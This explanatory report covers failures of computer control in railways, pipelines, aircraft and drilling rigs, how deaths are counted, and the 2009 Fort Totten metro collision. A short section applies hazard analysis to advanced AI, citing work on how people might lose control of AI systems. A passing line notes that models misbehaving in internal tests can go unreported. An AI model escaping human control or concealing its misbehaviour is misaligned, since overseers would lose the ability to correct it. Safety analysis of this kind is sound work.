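# Failures of computer-controlled trains, pipelines, aircraft and drilling rigs, and how to rank them against the hazards of advanced AI

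## What does it mean for a computer to control a train, a pipeline, an aircraft or a drilling rig?

A control system is a set of sensors, computers and powered equipment that keeps a physical process in a desired state. Railways use them to keep trains apart, and pipeline companies use them to move oil and gas over long distances. Airliners fly most of each journey on them, and drilling crews depend on them to manage the pressure in a well. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computers and networks that act on physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Failures of these systems can kill people, and official investigators have studied the accidents and published their findings for decades.

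To understand what those records show about how computer control fails and whom it harms, we need to know what the computer does in each system and what backup is in place when it goes wrong. We also need to know this to judge whether hazards with a record of deaths should rank above hazards with little or no record, particularly those some researchers expect from advanced AI.

### The control loop

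The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a controller runs a physical process. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller, which is now usually a computer. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, changes the process by carrying out the command. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats, in some systems every few milliseconds. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the outcome, and in manual mode people do all of the controlling. Human supervisors oversee the loop by watching displays, changing set points and taking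 over when something looks wrong.

On a metro with automatic train control, electrical circuits in the rails detect which stretches of track a train occupies. The equipment then transmits speed commands that keep each train a safe distance behind the one ahead, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) description of the Washington system. Motors and brakes carry out the commands while an operator on board or staff in a control centre supervise.

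A pipeline's sensors report data such as pressure and flow to a control room that may be hundreds of miles away. A human controller there reads the data and sends commands back to valves and pumps (NTSB, *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, 2005).

In an aircraft, sensors measure airspeed, altitude and attitude. The autopilot compares these measurements with the path the crew has selected and adjusts the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Besides the autopilot, many airliners carry flight-control computers, which interpret or limit control inputs, including those the pilots make by hand.

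On a drilling rig, the crew pumps heavy fluid down the well, and sensors track its pressure and volume as it goes down and comes back up. If more comes back than went down, oil or gas may be entering the well. Computers hold the pumps and hoists to their set points, and on many floating rigs another computer runs the thrusters that keep the vessel above the well. The driller at the console still has to judge what the returning fluid means.

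These examples mix full automatic control with remote supervision by people. Remote supervision usually relies on supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA. In a SCADA system, a server in a control centre connects by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to small computers at the field sites, which read the sensors and work the valves. The server polls each site at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and watches for urgent alarms in between, so the operator's data is always slightly out of date. Some field devices also run their own programs and can act without instructions from the centre. Railways use SCADA too, to monitor signals, traction power and ticket machines, and in NIST's example the system can stop a train before it reaches a flooded section.

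Automatic control and remote supervision go wrong in different ways. An automatic loop keeps running when nobody is paying attention, so its supervisor has to notice that it has gone wrong and step in, perhaps with little time. Under remote supervision, a person is part of the loop, and nothing happens until that person has understood the data, unless local equipment acts by itself. Engineers choose between the two partly on speed. People cannot reliably make the constant small corrections that hold an aircraft on its path for ten hours. But a fall in pipeline pressure may come from a leak or from a pump being switched off, and companies have tended to leave that judgement to a human controller.

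### Control and protection

A control system works continuously to keep a process where its operators want it. A protection system is a separate layer that acts only to stop a dangerous state. Examples include emergency brakes, shut-off valves and blowout preventers, which are stacks of valves and cutting rams that crews use to seal a well in an emergency. The standard protection system in refineries and chemical plants is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in one could not spread to the other.

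One weakness of protection systems is that they sit idle most of the time. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes operation as low-demand when a safety function has to act no more than once a year. Operators soon notice a broken control valve, but a broken emergency valve may go unnoticed until it is needed, unless maintenance staff test it first. Aviation engineers call a fault a latent failure if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs.

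Control and safety functions are also less separate in practice than on paper. Some modern plants run both on integrated equipment, partly so that the safety layer can pass information to the controls. On Washington's metro, automatic train protection, which keeps trains apart and limits their speed, is a subsystem of automatic train control, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025). The integration goes further on some airliners, where the same computers move the control surfaces and block inputs that would stall the aircraft. When an investigator writes that "the safety system" failed, that system may therefore never have been fully separate from the controls.

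### Why a train can stop and an aircraft cannot

Fail-safe design means that a fault puts the system into a harmless state. Railways have long used a version called the closed circuit principle. The US Code of Federal Regulations (*49 C.F.R. § 236.786 Principle, closed circuit*) defines it as a design in which the circuit normally carries current and any interruption forces the equipment into its most restrictive condition. A clear signal needs a live circuit, so a broken wire or a dead battery turns the signal to stop. Section 236.5 of the same code (eCFR text) requires the principle for control circuits that affect the safety of train operation.

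This works because a train can stop safely when something fails. Once stopped, it has no kinetic energy to dissipate, the rails hold it up, and the passengers can wait. But the train behind must still be warned, and a fault that keeps current flowing where a train is standing prevents that warning.

An aircraft in flight has no such state. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, gives as one safety constraint that an aircraft must keep enough lift to stay airborne unless it is landing. Switching everything off would violate that constraint at once. Fail-safe therefore has a different meaning in aviation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and must show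 that no such failure would be catastrophic. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and generally counts any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. Protections include duplicate systems, physical separation between them, warnings to the crew and procedures for responding, though the FAA says that one of these techniques alone is seldom enough.

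Pipelines and rigs fall somewhere in between. A pipeline company can stop its pumps and close its valves, but liquid already in the line keeps draining through a hole, and closing a valve too fast against moving oil can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipe. The reservoir under a drilling rig stays under pressure whatever the crew does. The main rams of a blowout preventer, which seal the well, stay open until stored hydraulic pressure drives them shut. Loss of power alone will not close them, so designers add automatic triggers that release the stored pressure when the rig loses contact with the equipment on the seabed.

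### The vocabulary of hazards and incidents

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Two trains too close together on one track are a hazard, and so is excessive pressure in a deep-water well. Although flight can end badly, "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because nobody wants to prevent aircraft from flying. A hazard does not always cause a loss, since a plant can release toxic gas and harm no one if the wind blows the gas away from people.

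An accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss, which includes loss of life in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation authorities use "incident" only for events short of an accident, but in its broadest sense the word covers any unwanted event, harmful or harmless, that someone has reason to report. The broad sense is better for comparing industries.

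Accident counts mean little without exposure, the amount of activity over which the accidents occurred, measured in flights, train-miles, pipeline-miles or hours. Ten accidents in a million flights is a hundred times the rate of ten in a hundred million. The FAA calculates the likelihood of a failure condition by dividing the number of times it is expected to occur over the working life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA also uses "exposure time" in a narrower sense, to mean the period between one moment when an item is known to work and the next.

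A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a shared power supply, both fail together on about one flight in 20,000. That is some fifty times as often, even though each sensor is as reliable as before. One of the FAA's examples of a common-cause failure involves a sensor that feeds several systems, and the agency treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under the American rules for train-control products, in *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*, an analysis likewise may not assume independence where a common-cause failure exists.

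### Where the loop can fail

A control loop can fail because its sensor is wrong. The computer then responds correctly to a situation that does not exist, as when a track circuit misses a train and the line ahead appears empty. A loop can also fail when the measurement is right but the logic is wrong, often because the program follows a specification that left out a case. Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Although no part of any car had failed, the ferry's movement disabled all of the company's cars on board, and their drivers could not drive off at the other side.

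A control system with sound software can still fail if it is configured wrongly, for example with a bad alarm threshold, an outdated map or a warning that somebody disabled during maintenance and forgot to turn back on. An actuator may also fail to carry out the computer's command because a valve sticks, the brakes are worn or a cutting ram meets pipe that it cannot cut.

The human supervisor can also receive false or confusing information about the system. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists a control board that did not give its operators accurate information among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion, and finds that few of the causes were random device failures. A subtler problem is mode confusion, in which operators believe the automation is doing one thing while it is doing another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007)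 notes several aircraft accidents attributed to mode confusion, in which the software worked as designed but not as the pilots expected.

The last case is a hostile command, a valid instruction from someone who should not be giving it. Every component may be working correctly when this happens. NIST warns that redundancy, the standard defence against breakdowns, may not be enough here. This is because a backup computer will execute a forged command as readily as the main computer will.

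HSE examined 34 control-system incidents for *Out of control* (2003), a booklet whose case analysis dates from 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes as inadequate specification (44 per cent), changes after commissioning (20 per cent), design and implementation (15 per cent), operation and maintenance (15 per cent), and installation and commissioning (6 per cent). On these figures, 65 per cent of the incidents had their main cause in place before normal operation began. The sample is small and old, and HSE assembled it to teach engineers, so it suggests where problems start but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

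The National Research Council observes that accidents usually have several causes and that software is rarely the only one. This report therefore counts a death as computer-related if a computer system contributed to the accident, whether or not its software was faulty.

### Advanced AI and the charge of speculation

Advanced AI here means general-purpose AI systems, at or beyond today's frontier, that can pursue long tasks with little supervision. A train-control computer has a narrow job and a program that engineers wrote out in full, whereas developers train an AI model and then learn much of what it can do by testing it. Some safety researchers nevertheless analyse both in the same terms. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson and Thomas's method to frontier AI, on the principle that harm follows when inadequate control lets a system violate its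 safety constraints. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Fillingham, Vergani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework to describe how people might lose control of an AI system. Critics have called the gravest of these hazards speculative because there are no recorded accidents to count, although incident reports from 2026 describe some lesser ones. This is a serious objection, but the lack of a record doesn't settle the matter by itself. The FAA, for example, requires manufacturers to guard against catastrophic failures that it expects never to occur in the whole service life of an aircraft type. However, aviation engineers can estimate how unlikely such a failure is from long experience with similar parts and designs, which advanced AI mostly lacks.

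## How many people have these failures killed, and how good is the count?

Nobody knows how many people have died in accidents to which computers contributed. The most careful estimate, by the sociologist MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines* (1996), is about 1,100 deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a full census since then. The partial counts differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because their compilers collected different events and used different rules for when a computer counts as a cause.

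### How an accident gets into a record

Independent investigations produce the best evidence. After an airliner crash or a serious train collision, a body like the NTSB examines the wreckage, tests the equipment and publishes its findings. It did this after the 2009 train collision near Fort Totten in Washington, which killed nine people. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only selected accidents in other kinds of transport.

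Regulators also require companies to report any event that meets a set threshold, such as a death, a hospital stay or a spill of a certain size. These reports cover far more events than investigations do, but the company that had the accident fills in the form, often before anyone has worked out the cause.

We learn about near misses mostly through confidential schemes such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives pilots and air traffic controllers some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes. MacKenzie considers aviation's incident reporting a model, since people have less reason to hide a mistake when nobody will blame them for it. Such reports are good for finding hazards, but a rise in their number may only mean that more people are reporting.

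Volunteers keep records too. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist, began collecting reports of computer failures in a professional newsletter, *Software Engineering Notes*, after its launch in 1976, and in 1985 he opened an online forum called RISKS. Readers send in cases, usually from the press, and a moderator selects them. Contributors were asked to keep their submissions relevant, sound and objective, according to the notice at the head of a January 1993 issue, which carried Kling's *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science* (1993). In practice a fatal accident gets in if an English-language newspaper covered it and a reader noticed that a computer was involved. Neumann (2015) warned in his index to the collection, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, that many recent cases were missing because the file had become increasingly laborious to maintain.

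Other researchers build datasets by searching news archives for words such as "glitch". AI incident databases also rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly press reports, and its editors decide whether an AI system was implicated in a harm or near harm. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. A company whose model misbehaves in an internal test can keep the event out of both by not telling anyone.

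### MacKenzie's count

MacKenzie first published his study in 1994 as "Computer-Related Accidental Death" in the journal *Science and Public Policy*. He searched every issue of the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* for deaths, and tried to find an official inquiry or independent investigation for each case. If he found neither but a computer's involvement was plausible, he generally kept the case and marked the evidence as poor. He suspected that the newsletter missed factory accidents, so he also asked robot manufacturers and Britain's Health and Safety Executive about them. He found that the newsletter covered fatal robot accidents well but covered accidents with other automated machinery badly.

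MacKenzie counted an accident only if a computer was causally important to it, though the computer did not have to malfunction. He included accidents in which a confusing display contributed to a human mistake, or in which operators carried on with something dangerous because they trusted the computer too much. He left out the victims of computerised weapons that worked as intended. Martin, reviewing the book, called these terms narrow because they exclude both those victims and deaths in the manufacture of computers.

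His total was 1,075 deaths, plus an unknown number of cancer patients that the medical evidence put only in the "tens". He sorted them by their main computer-related cause:

| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or disturbance | 48 | 22 in US military helicopter crashes, 1982–87 (cause disputed) |
| Software error | 30 | 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, 1991 |
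| Human-computer interaction | 988 plus "tens" | 290 aboard an Iranian airliner, 1988 |
| Insufficient data | 9 | 2 in cars that accelerated unexpectedly (doubtful) |

Nearly all the physical cases involved stray radio signals or other electromagnetic interference. When an Argentine missile hit the British warship *Sheffield* in 1982, for instance, the ship's own satellite transmission was interfering with the equipment that should have warned of the attack. The cancer patients are classed under human-computer interaction. From 1982 to 1991, staff at a hospital in North Staffordshire manually applied a correction to radiation doses without realising that their new planning software already applied it. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation. Many of them would have died anyway, so nobody could give an exact number of deaths the error caused.

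Three airliners, lost in 1979, 1983 and 1988, account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths. The first flew into Antarctica. Soviet air defences shot down the second, a Korean aircraft that had strayed off course. A US Navy cruiser shot down the third, an Iranian aircraft that the cruiser's crew mistook for an attacking fighter. Readers who don't count deaths from deliberately fired missiles as accidents can drop the Korean and Iranian airliners from MacKenzie's list, which removes 559 deaths, more than half the total.

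Trains, pipelines and drilling rigs do not appear on MacKenzie's list. This is weak evidence that their computers had caused no deaths by 1992, because he relied on reports from newspapers and RISKS readers.

MacKenzie set the margin of 1,000 deaths by judgment, not statistical calculation. He reasoned that a strict critic could throw out most of the cases but would need bizarre definitions to get the count much below 100. He also thought under-reporting could hide at most about another 1,000 deaths, since a larger gap would require him to have missed or misclassified at least one catastrophe with several hundred victims. His range is therefore about 100 to about 2,000 deaths.

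MacKenzie was more confident in the finding that technical failure alone seldom killed anyone. He thought software had caused few deaths because engineers distrusted computers, and so kept them out of many dangerous functions or surrounded them with mechanical interlocks and backups. The low number therefore doesn't show that the software was good. He also warned that the past record was a poor guide to the future, because computers were becoming more complex and taking over more work on which lives depended.

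### Later counts

Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021), in *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, assembled 73 fatal cases from 1978 to 2014 in which they judged software a crucial contributing factor. They drew mainly on the RISKS reports, so their dataset can correct and extend MacKenzie's but can't independently confirm it. They sort the probable main causes into physical faults, software, a combination of the two, user-software interaction, and insufficient data, and grade the evidence for each case as good, poor or controversial. The dataset lists deaths by case, but its published description gives no total. They warn that the dataset is incomplete and that its death counts are research estimates.

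*Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) gives a much bigger estimate of about 15,000 deaths. The researchers collected 386,381 news articles published between 1980 and 2012 that contained the word "glitch", and a program grouped these into 58,577 stories. They then spent about 1,000 hours reading the articles behind 6,705 of the stories and found that 3,977 concerned software problems. Only 47 of those reported any deaths, with a total of at least 1,691. The researchers reached their estimate by scaling this total up to all the software stories in their collection.

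The figure of 1,691 is a count of deaths that journalists reported, including those they blamed only partly on software. The figure of 15,000 is much weaker. The researchers deliberately concentrated on stories with six or more articles, and an accident that kills 200 people is far more likely to get six articles than a frozen ticket machine. The stories they did not read were therefore probably less deadly, but the calculation treats them as equally deadly. The grouping method may also count some disasters twice, because it closes a story after a week without similar articles, and newspapers often return to a crash when the final investigation comes out. On the other hand, a search for "glitch" misses any fatal accident that reporters described with another word.

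Language models have since made this kind of search cheap. Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues (2024), in *FAIL*, used one to sort 137,427 articles from 11 news outlets and identified 2,457 distinct software failures between 2010 and 2022. They estimated that updating the database would cost about $50 for each year of news. They also found that the reported consequences became more severe over the decade. But this method can't find accidents that no newspaper covered, and Anandayuvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that journalists prefer sensational incidents and sometimes get the analysis wrong.

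Bernardi (2025) compiled a more recent table of well-known software failures, but it covers only selected cases. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and happened too late for MacKenzie, Ko and colleagues, or Sycofyllos and Enoiu to include. Adding those deaths to MacKenzie's total would raise it by almost a third.

### From 242 incidents to 17 million

The Repository of Industrial Security Incidents was an online database of events that had affected industrial control systems, and it was updated until 2015. Ogie (2017), in *Cyber Security Incidents on Critical Infrastructure and Industrial Networks*, analysed its 242 incidents from 1982 to 2014 and counted 673 deaths. Half of the incidents came from the United States, but Ogie notes that this may only mean American organisations were more willing to report them. About a third of the incidents involved no attack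 and had causes such as lightning strikes, incompatible antivirus programs and wrongly configured networks.

Three air crashes account for 610 of the 673 deaths, and the computer's role in each is debatable. Ogie attributes the 1997 Korean Air crash on Guam to a bug in a ground-based altitude warning system. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the main cause and the FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. Ogie also writes that a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, is believed to have caused the 2008 Spanair crash in Madrid. Spain's investigators found that the crew tried to take off without extending the wing flaps and that the cockpit warning for this mistake did not sound. Ogie lists a suspected computer failure for Air France flight 447, but the trouble began with ice in the airspeed sensors. Without these three crashes,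 the repository's total is 63 deaths in 32 years.

Joe Weiss, an American control-system engineer, has claimed more than 17 million control-system incidents, about 70,000 times as many as the repository held. A broader definition of "incident" could explain a gap that wide, but better reporting probably could not. One of NIST's definitions covers any event that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. It requires neither an attacker nor any harm, so a failed sensor can qualify, as can a bug that has not yet had any effect. The American federal information-security law of 2014 has a stricter definition, which covers events that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority" and so leaves out most ordinary breakdowns.

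The choice of unit can inflate a total even more. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten million cars with the same defect in the engine software. Counting defects gives a total of one, counting accidents may give zero, and counting affected machines gives ten million. The number of machines doesn't show how many accidents have happened, and it can't be compared with the repository's 242. Weiss keeps his database private, so outsiders can't check which unit he used for which entries.

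### One accident, several causes

The 28 deaths at Dhahran show how much the count depends on the rules for attributing deaths to a failure. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse where American soldiers were living. A Patriot missile battery was there to shoot down Scuds, but it never fired because its radar had failed to track the incoming missile.

MacKenzie traces the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time. It counted in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut it off after 24 binary digits. This made the time too short by about 0.0001 per cent. Programmers had later added a more accurate conversion to help the system track fast missiles, but at one place they forgot to call it. Two parts of the tracking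 calculation therefore used slightly different times, and the difference grew for as long as the system stayed on. By the evening of the attack the battery had run for more than 100 hours, and the error had reached about a third of a second. A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

MacKenzie classed this as a software error, since a line of code was missing. It could also be called a maintenance failure, because restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, and nobody had restarted it for four days. Others might blame management, because the Army already knew about the fault. It had warned users about "very long run times" and had sent out corrected software more than a week before the attack. But officials assumed that no unit would run a Patriot for so long, and the correction arrived the day after the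 attack. The failure could even be called a hardware limitation, because the computer's registers could hold only 24 digits, though this is the least convincing reading. Some people would say that the soldiers died from enemy action and that the case does not belong on a list of accidents.

These readings all fit the same facts. If a compiler counts the 28 deaths under maintenance or management, MacKenzie's total for software error falls from 30 to 2. Those two were patients who received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation machine, and the leading study of that case found that software was only one contributing factor there too. A rule that software must be the sole cause would leave no deaths in the category. A compiler who lists each accident under every contributing cause counts the Dhahran deaths several times, so the categories add up to more than the number of dead.

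Courts can instead divide the blame. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. According to eWeek's list of software-related deaths, a jury held a supplier of the aircraft's flight-management system 17 per cent responsible. Dividing the blame this way adds about 27 deaths to the total, compared with 159 under the contribution rule and none under a sole-cause rule.

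Even the number of deaths can depend on who compiles the count. Bernardi gives six deaths for the Therac-25. MacKenzie gives two, because one overdosed patient already had a terminal cancer and an autopsy found that another had died of cancer. Bernardi also gives 20 to 30 deaths for the collapse of the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system in 1992. MacKenzie leaves that case out because the coroners seem to have concluded that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients.

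Some searches find no deaths caused by software. A software engineer's 2005 essay, republished in Shape of Code's *The 520'th post*, describes searching the NTSB's aviation database for the word "software" in accidents since 2000. He read the 44 reports that came up and found that investigators had not attributed any of the accidents to software. He was counting only accidents blamed on software, but a computer can contribute to a crash without getting most of the blame, as the Cali case shows.

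### What the counts miss

MacKenzie suspected that software errors and electromagnetic interference were under-reported as causes of accidents because they usually leave no physical trace. Investigators can often find a broken part after a crash, but to identify one of these faults they have to reproduce the conditions and see whether it recurs. MacKenzie also quotes a safety specialist, Martyn Thomas, who suggested that investigators are more than twice as likely to blame a pilot who died in the crash as one who survived.

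Official reporting systems miss events as well. The British health service's national system recorded 10,800 events a year that caused serious harm or death, whether or not computers were involved. The true number is higher, according to an estimate in a lecture published by Gresham College (2018).

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) observes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. A factory worker crushed by an automated hoist may get a paragraph in the local paper, and his employer doesn't want more coverage. In British data that MacKenzie cites, computer-controlled machinery caused 14 major and 40 minor injuries for every death, and hardly any of these injuries would have made the news. Heavy coverage also doesn't mean that a problem was deadly. Of the 100 software stories that received the most attention in Ko and colleagues' collection, only one reported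 a death, and 66 involved people having to wait for something, such as a flight or a chance to vote.

Hindsight can also distort the record by making a design flaw look more certain to kill than it was. When the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, they believed it was descending towards them, although their computer was correctly tracking it as it climbed. The Navy's investigators pointed out that the ship's large display could not show altitude in real time. The missing altitude looks like an obvious cause now that we know the outcome, but crews may have used the same kind of display many times without harm, and nobody records those occasions. A list of accidents can also hide flaws that have not yet caused one.

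The biggest gap is in data on exposure. MacKenzie could not turn deaths into a risk because he had no figures for the hours flown in computer-controlled aircraft, the hours people worked near robots or the number of treatments given by computerised radiation machines. He could say only that a worldwide total of no more than about 2,000 deaths was modest compared with the 4,274 people who died on Britain's roads in 1992 alone. To judge whether the computers had increased or reduced deaths, he would also have needed the death rate for the same activities without computers. That rate does not exist for some activities, such as shooting down a ballistic missile, because it is hard to imagine how anyone could do them without a computer.

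## How have computer-controlled trains failed?

No train accident appears in MacKenzie's count of computer-related deaths, which ends in 1992. Since then, failures of train-control equipment have contributed to three collisions that killed 344 people, at Fort Totten in Washington in 2009, near Wenzhou in China in 2011, and in the Balasore district of India in 2023. Official investigators have also explained a collision during testing in Hong Kong in 2019 and a loss of data on a Welsh railway in 2017 that caused no accident. In all five cases, the equipment let a train move, or move fast, when it should have stopped or slowed it. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, the opposite of a fail-safe one.

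### How the equipment keeps trains apart

Railways divide their lines into sections called blocks. On Washington's metro, these are between 39 and 1,565 feet long, and each has a track circuit, an electrical circuit that includes the two rails. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives with the right code and enough strength, the receiver supplies current to a relay, an electrically operated switch. The current lifts the relay's moving part, which indicates that the block is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay loses its current and drops, which indicates that the block is occupied.

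Under the closed circuit principle, a broken cable normally at worst stops a train for another that isn't there. But any signal that closely resembles the right one, from any source, will hold the relay up and show the track as clear.

Track circuits show where trains are, and the interlocking stops two trains from taking conflicting paths through a junction. It allows a train to take a route only if the switches (the movable rails) are in the right position and no other train has a conflicting route. If two lines merge, for example, and one train already has a route across the junction, the interlocking keeps the signal on the other line at red until that train has passed. Older interlockings use levers or relays, but the one described in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), is a computer.

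In Washington, automatic train protection sets a safe speed for each train based on the occupied blocks and the state of any interlocking ahead of it. It sends the speed command through the rails, but only into a block whose track circuit reads as occupied. A train that receives no command defaults to a limit of 0 mph and brakes.

Braking is usually the safe response to a missing command. But if a track circuit fails to detect a train, that train may stop for lack of a command while the train behind it receives permission to continue. The program that calculates the speeds can't correct this mistake because it uses only the current state of the track circuits and keeps no record of the trains' earlier positions.

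### Fort Totten

Much of Washington's signalling dated from the 1970s, and the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) was replacing it in stages. On the night of 16 June 2009, a crew began fitting a new impedance bond, the part that connects the transmitter to the rails, to a 738-foot track circuit north of Fort Totten station. The electronics in the station's control room, which WMATA planned to replace the following week, came from a different manufacturer. The relay would not stay up until the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent.

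The higher power made a harmless defect dangerous. The transmitter's transistors were producing unwanted pulses, known as parasitic oscillation, which spread through the metal racks in the control room and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The pulses were synchronized with the coded signal, so the receiver responded to them as if they were the real signal. A train's wheels could divert the signal in the rails but not these pulses, so the relay stayed up and the block read as vacant with a train standing in it. The fault was also erratic, and in later tests of the Fort Totten equipment the pulses did not cause a loss of detection at 30 or 60 per cent power.

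For five days, the track circuit failed to detect almost every train that entered the block. Each train lost its speed command and began to slow down. None of them collided, because they were moving fast enough to coast into the next block, where the equipment detected them and normal commands resumed. The NTSB found no record that any operator had reported the problem.

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely in rush-hour traffic. Its operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop at the right place on the platform. He entered the faulty block at about 25 mph, although the limit was 45. When the train's speed command fell to 0, it was moving too slowly to coast out and stopped with its whole length inside the block. He assumed the system had commanded the stop because of the train ahead. Manual driving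 did not cause the loss of detection, and the NTSB notes that congestion could also have slowed an automatically driven train enough to stop there.

Train 112 was behind him in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m., while the equipment could still detect train 214, train 112's speed command fell from 55 mph to 0 and it came to a stop. The operator announced that there was a train ahead. The system then stopped detecting train 214, and at 4:57:20 the speed command returned to 55 mph. Train 112 accelerated towards the stopped train, which its operator could not yet see because of a curve and fencing. The collision cut the track's power supply at 4:58:08, 48 seconds after the command returned. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed and concluded that the operator had too little time to stop once the other train came into full view. She and eight passengers died.

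Staff in the control centre had no useful warning. Their software generated an alarm when a track circuit seemed to detect a train that wasn't there or miss one that was. It produced about 8,000 of these alarms a week, about one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits caused most of them. WMATA classified the alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

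The same software also removed trains from the display. Faulty track circuits often made nonexistent trains appear, so the program deleted, without an alarm, any train whose blocks had all read as vacant for 30 seconds. It created and deleted more than 1,000 false trains a week. A real train that stopped in a faulty block could disappear from the display in the same way. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

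### The warning from Rosslyn

The same kind of fault had nearly caused two collisions four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a track circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a stopped train. The operator of the next train saw it and braked by hand, stopping about 50 feet short. When the line moved again, his train entered the same block and also went undetected. The operator behind him stopped about 20 feet short of it.

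WMATA's engineers soon identified the faulty track circuit, but not the cause of the fault. They suspected an electrical fault between two cables that ran side by side for 3,100 feet. When they cut a tie holding the cables together, the circuit began to detect trains again, so they could not fully test the idea. They then replaced every component. One engineer kept the old electronics in his office and examined them, but his instrument could not measure high enough frequencies to reveal the oscillation. Investigators found the oscillation when they tested the same parts after the Fort Totten accident. Stored data also showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date with records and more than 16 years before the near misses.

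Even without knowing the cause, the engineers learned to find circuits that failed this way. Technicians check a track circuit by laying a conductor called a shunt across the rails in place of a train's wheels. WMATA's standard instruction required only one shunt, ten feet from the transmitter. The Rosslyn circuit could pass a test at either end and still fail in the middle, so within two weeks WMATA issued a bulletin that required a test in the middle too.

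The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA, reports that investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, none of whom knew of this bulletin, although all six were working there when WMATA issued it. After a collision in 1996, the NTSB had asked WMATA to make sure that staff received and understood safety notices. WMATA responded by requiring employees to sign for them, but a signature doesn't show that someone has changed how they work.

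The crew leader at Fort Totten said she had tested the new installation in three places and it had passed each time. The investigators doubted that she had tested the middle, because the circuit consistently failed there when they tried it. Other technicians routinely checked the circuit after the installation, using a single shunt near the transmitter, and it passed. The crew also watched two trains go by and noticed nothing wrong, although recorded data show that the circuit did not detect the first. They did report that the circuit was switching between vacant and occupied with no train present. The maintenance desk opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision.

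The problem went beyond one crew's mistake. Another track circuit, on the other side of Fort Totten station, repeatedly failed to detect trains from December 2007, even though technicians adjusted it and recorded it as verified several times. The failures stopped only after WMATA replaced the circuit's electronics in August 2009.

After Rosslyn, WMATA's engineers had also written a program that searched stored data for trains the track circuits had failed to detect. Even a four-car train takes more than three seconds to clear a block after entering the next one, so if a block showed as vacant sooner than that, its circuit had probably stopped detecting the train. The engineers recommended running the program once a month, but a WMATA manager found no record that anyone had. A monthly search might still have missed the Fort Totten fault, which had been dangerous for only five days.

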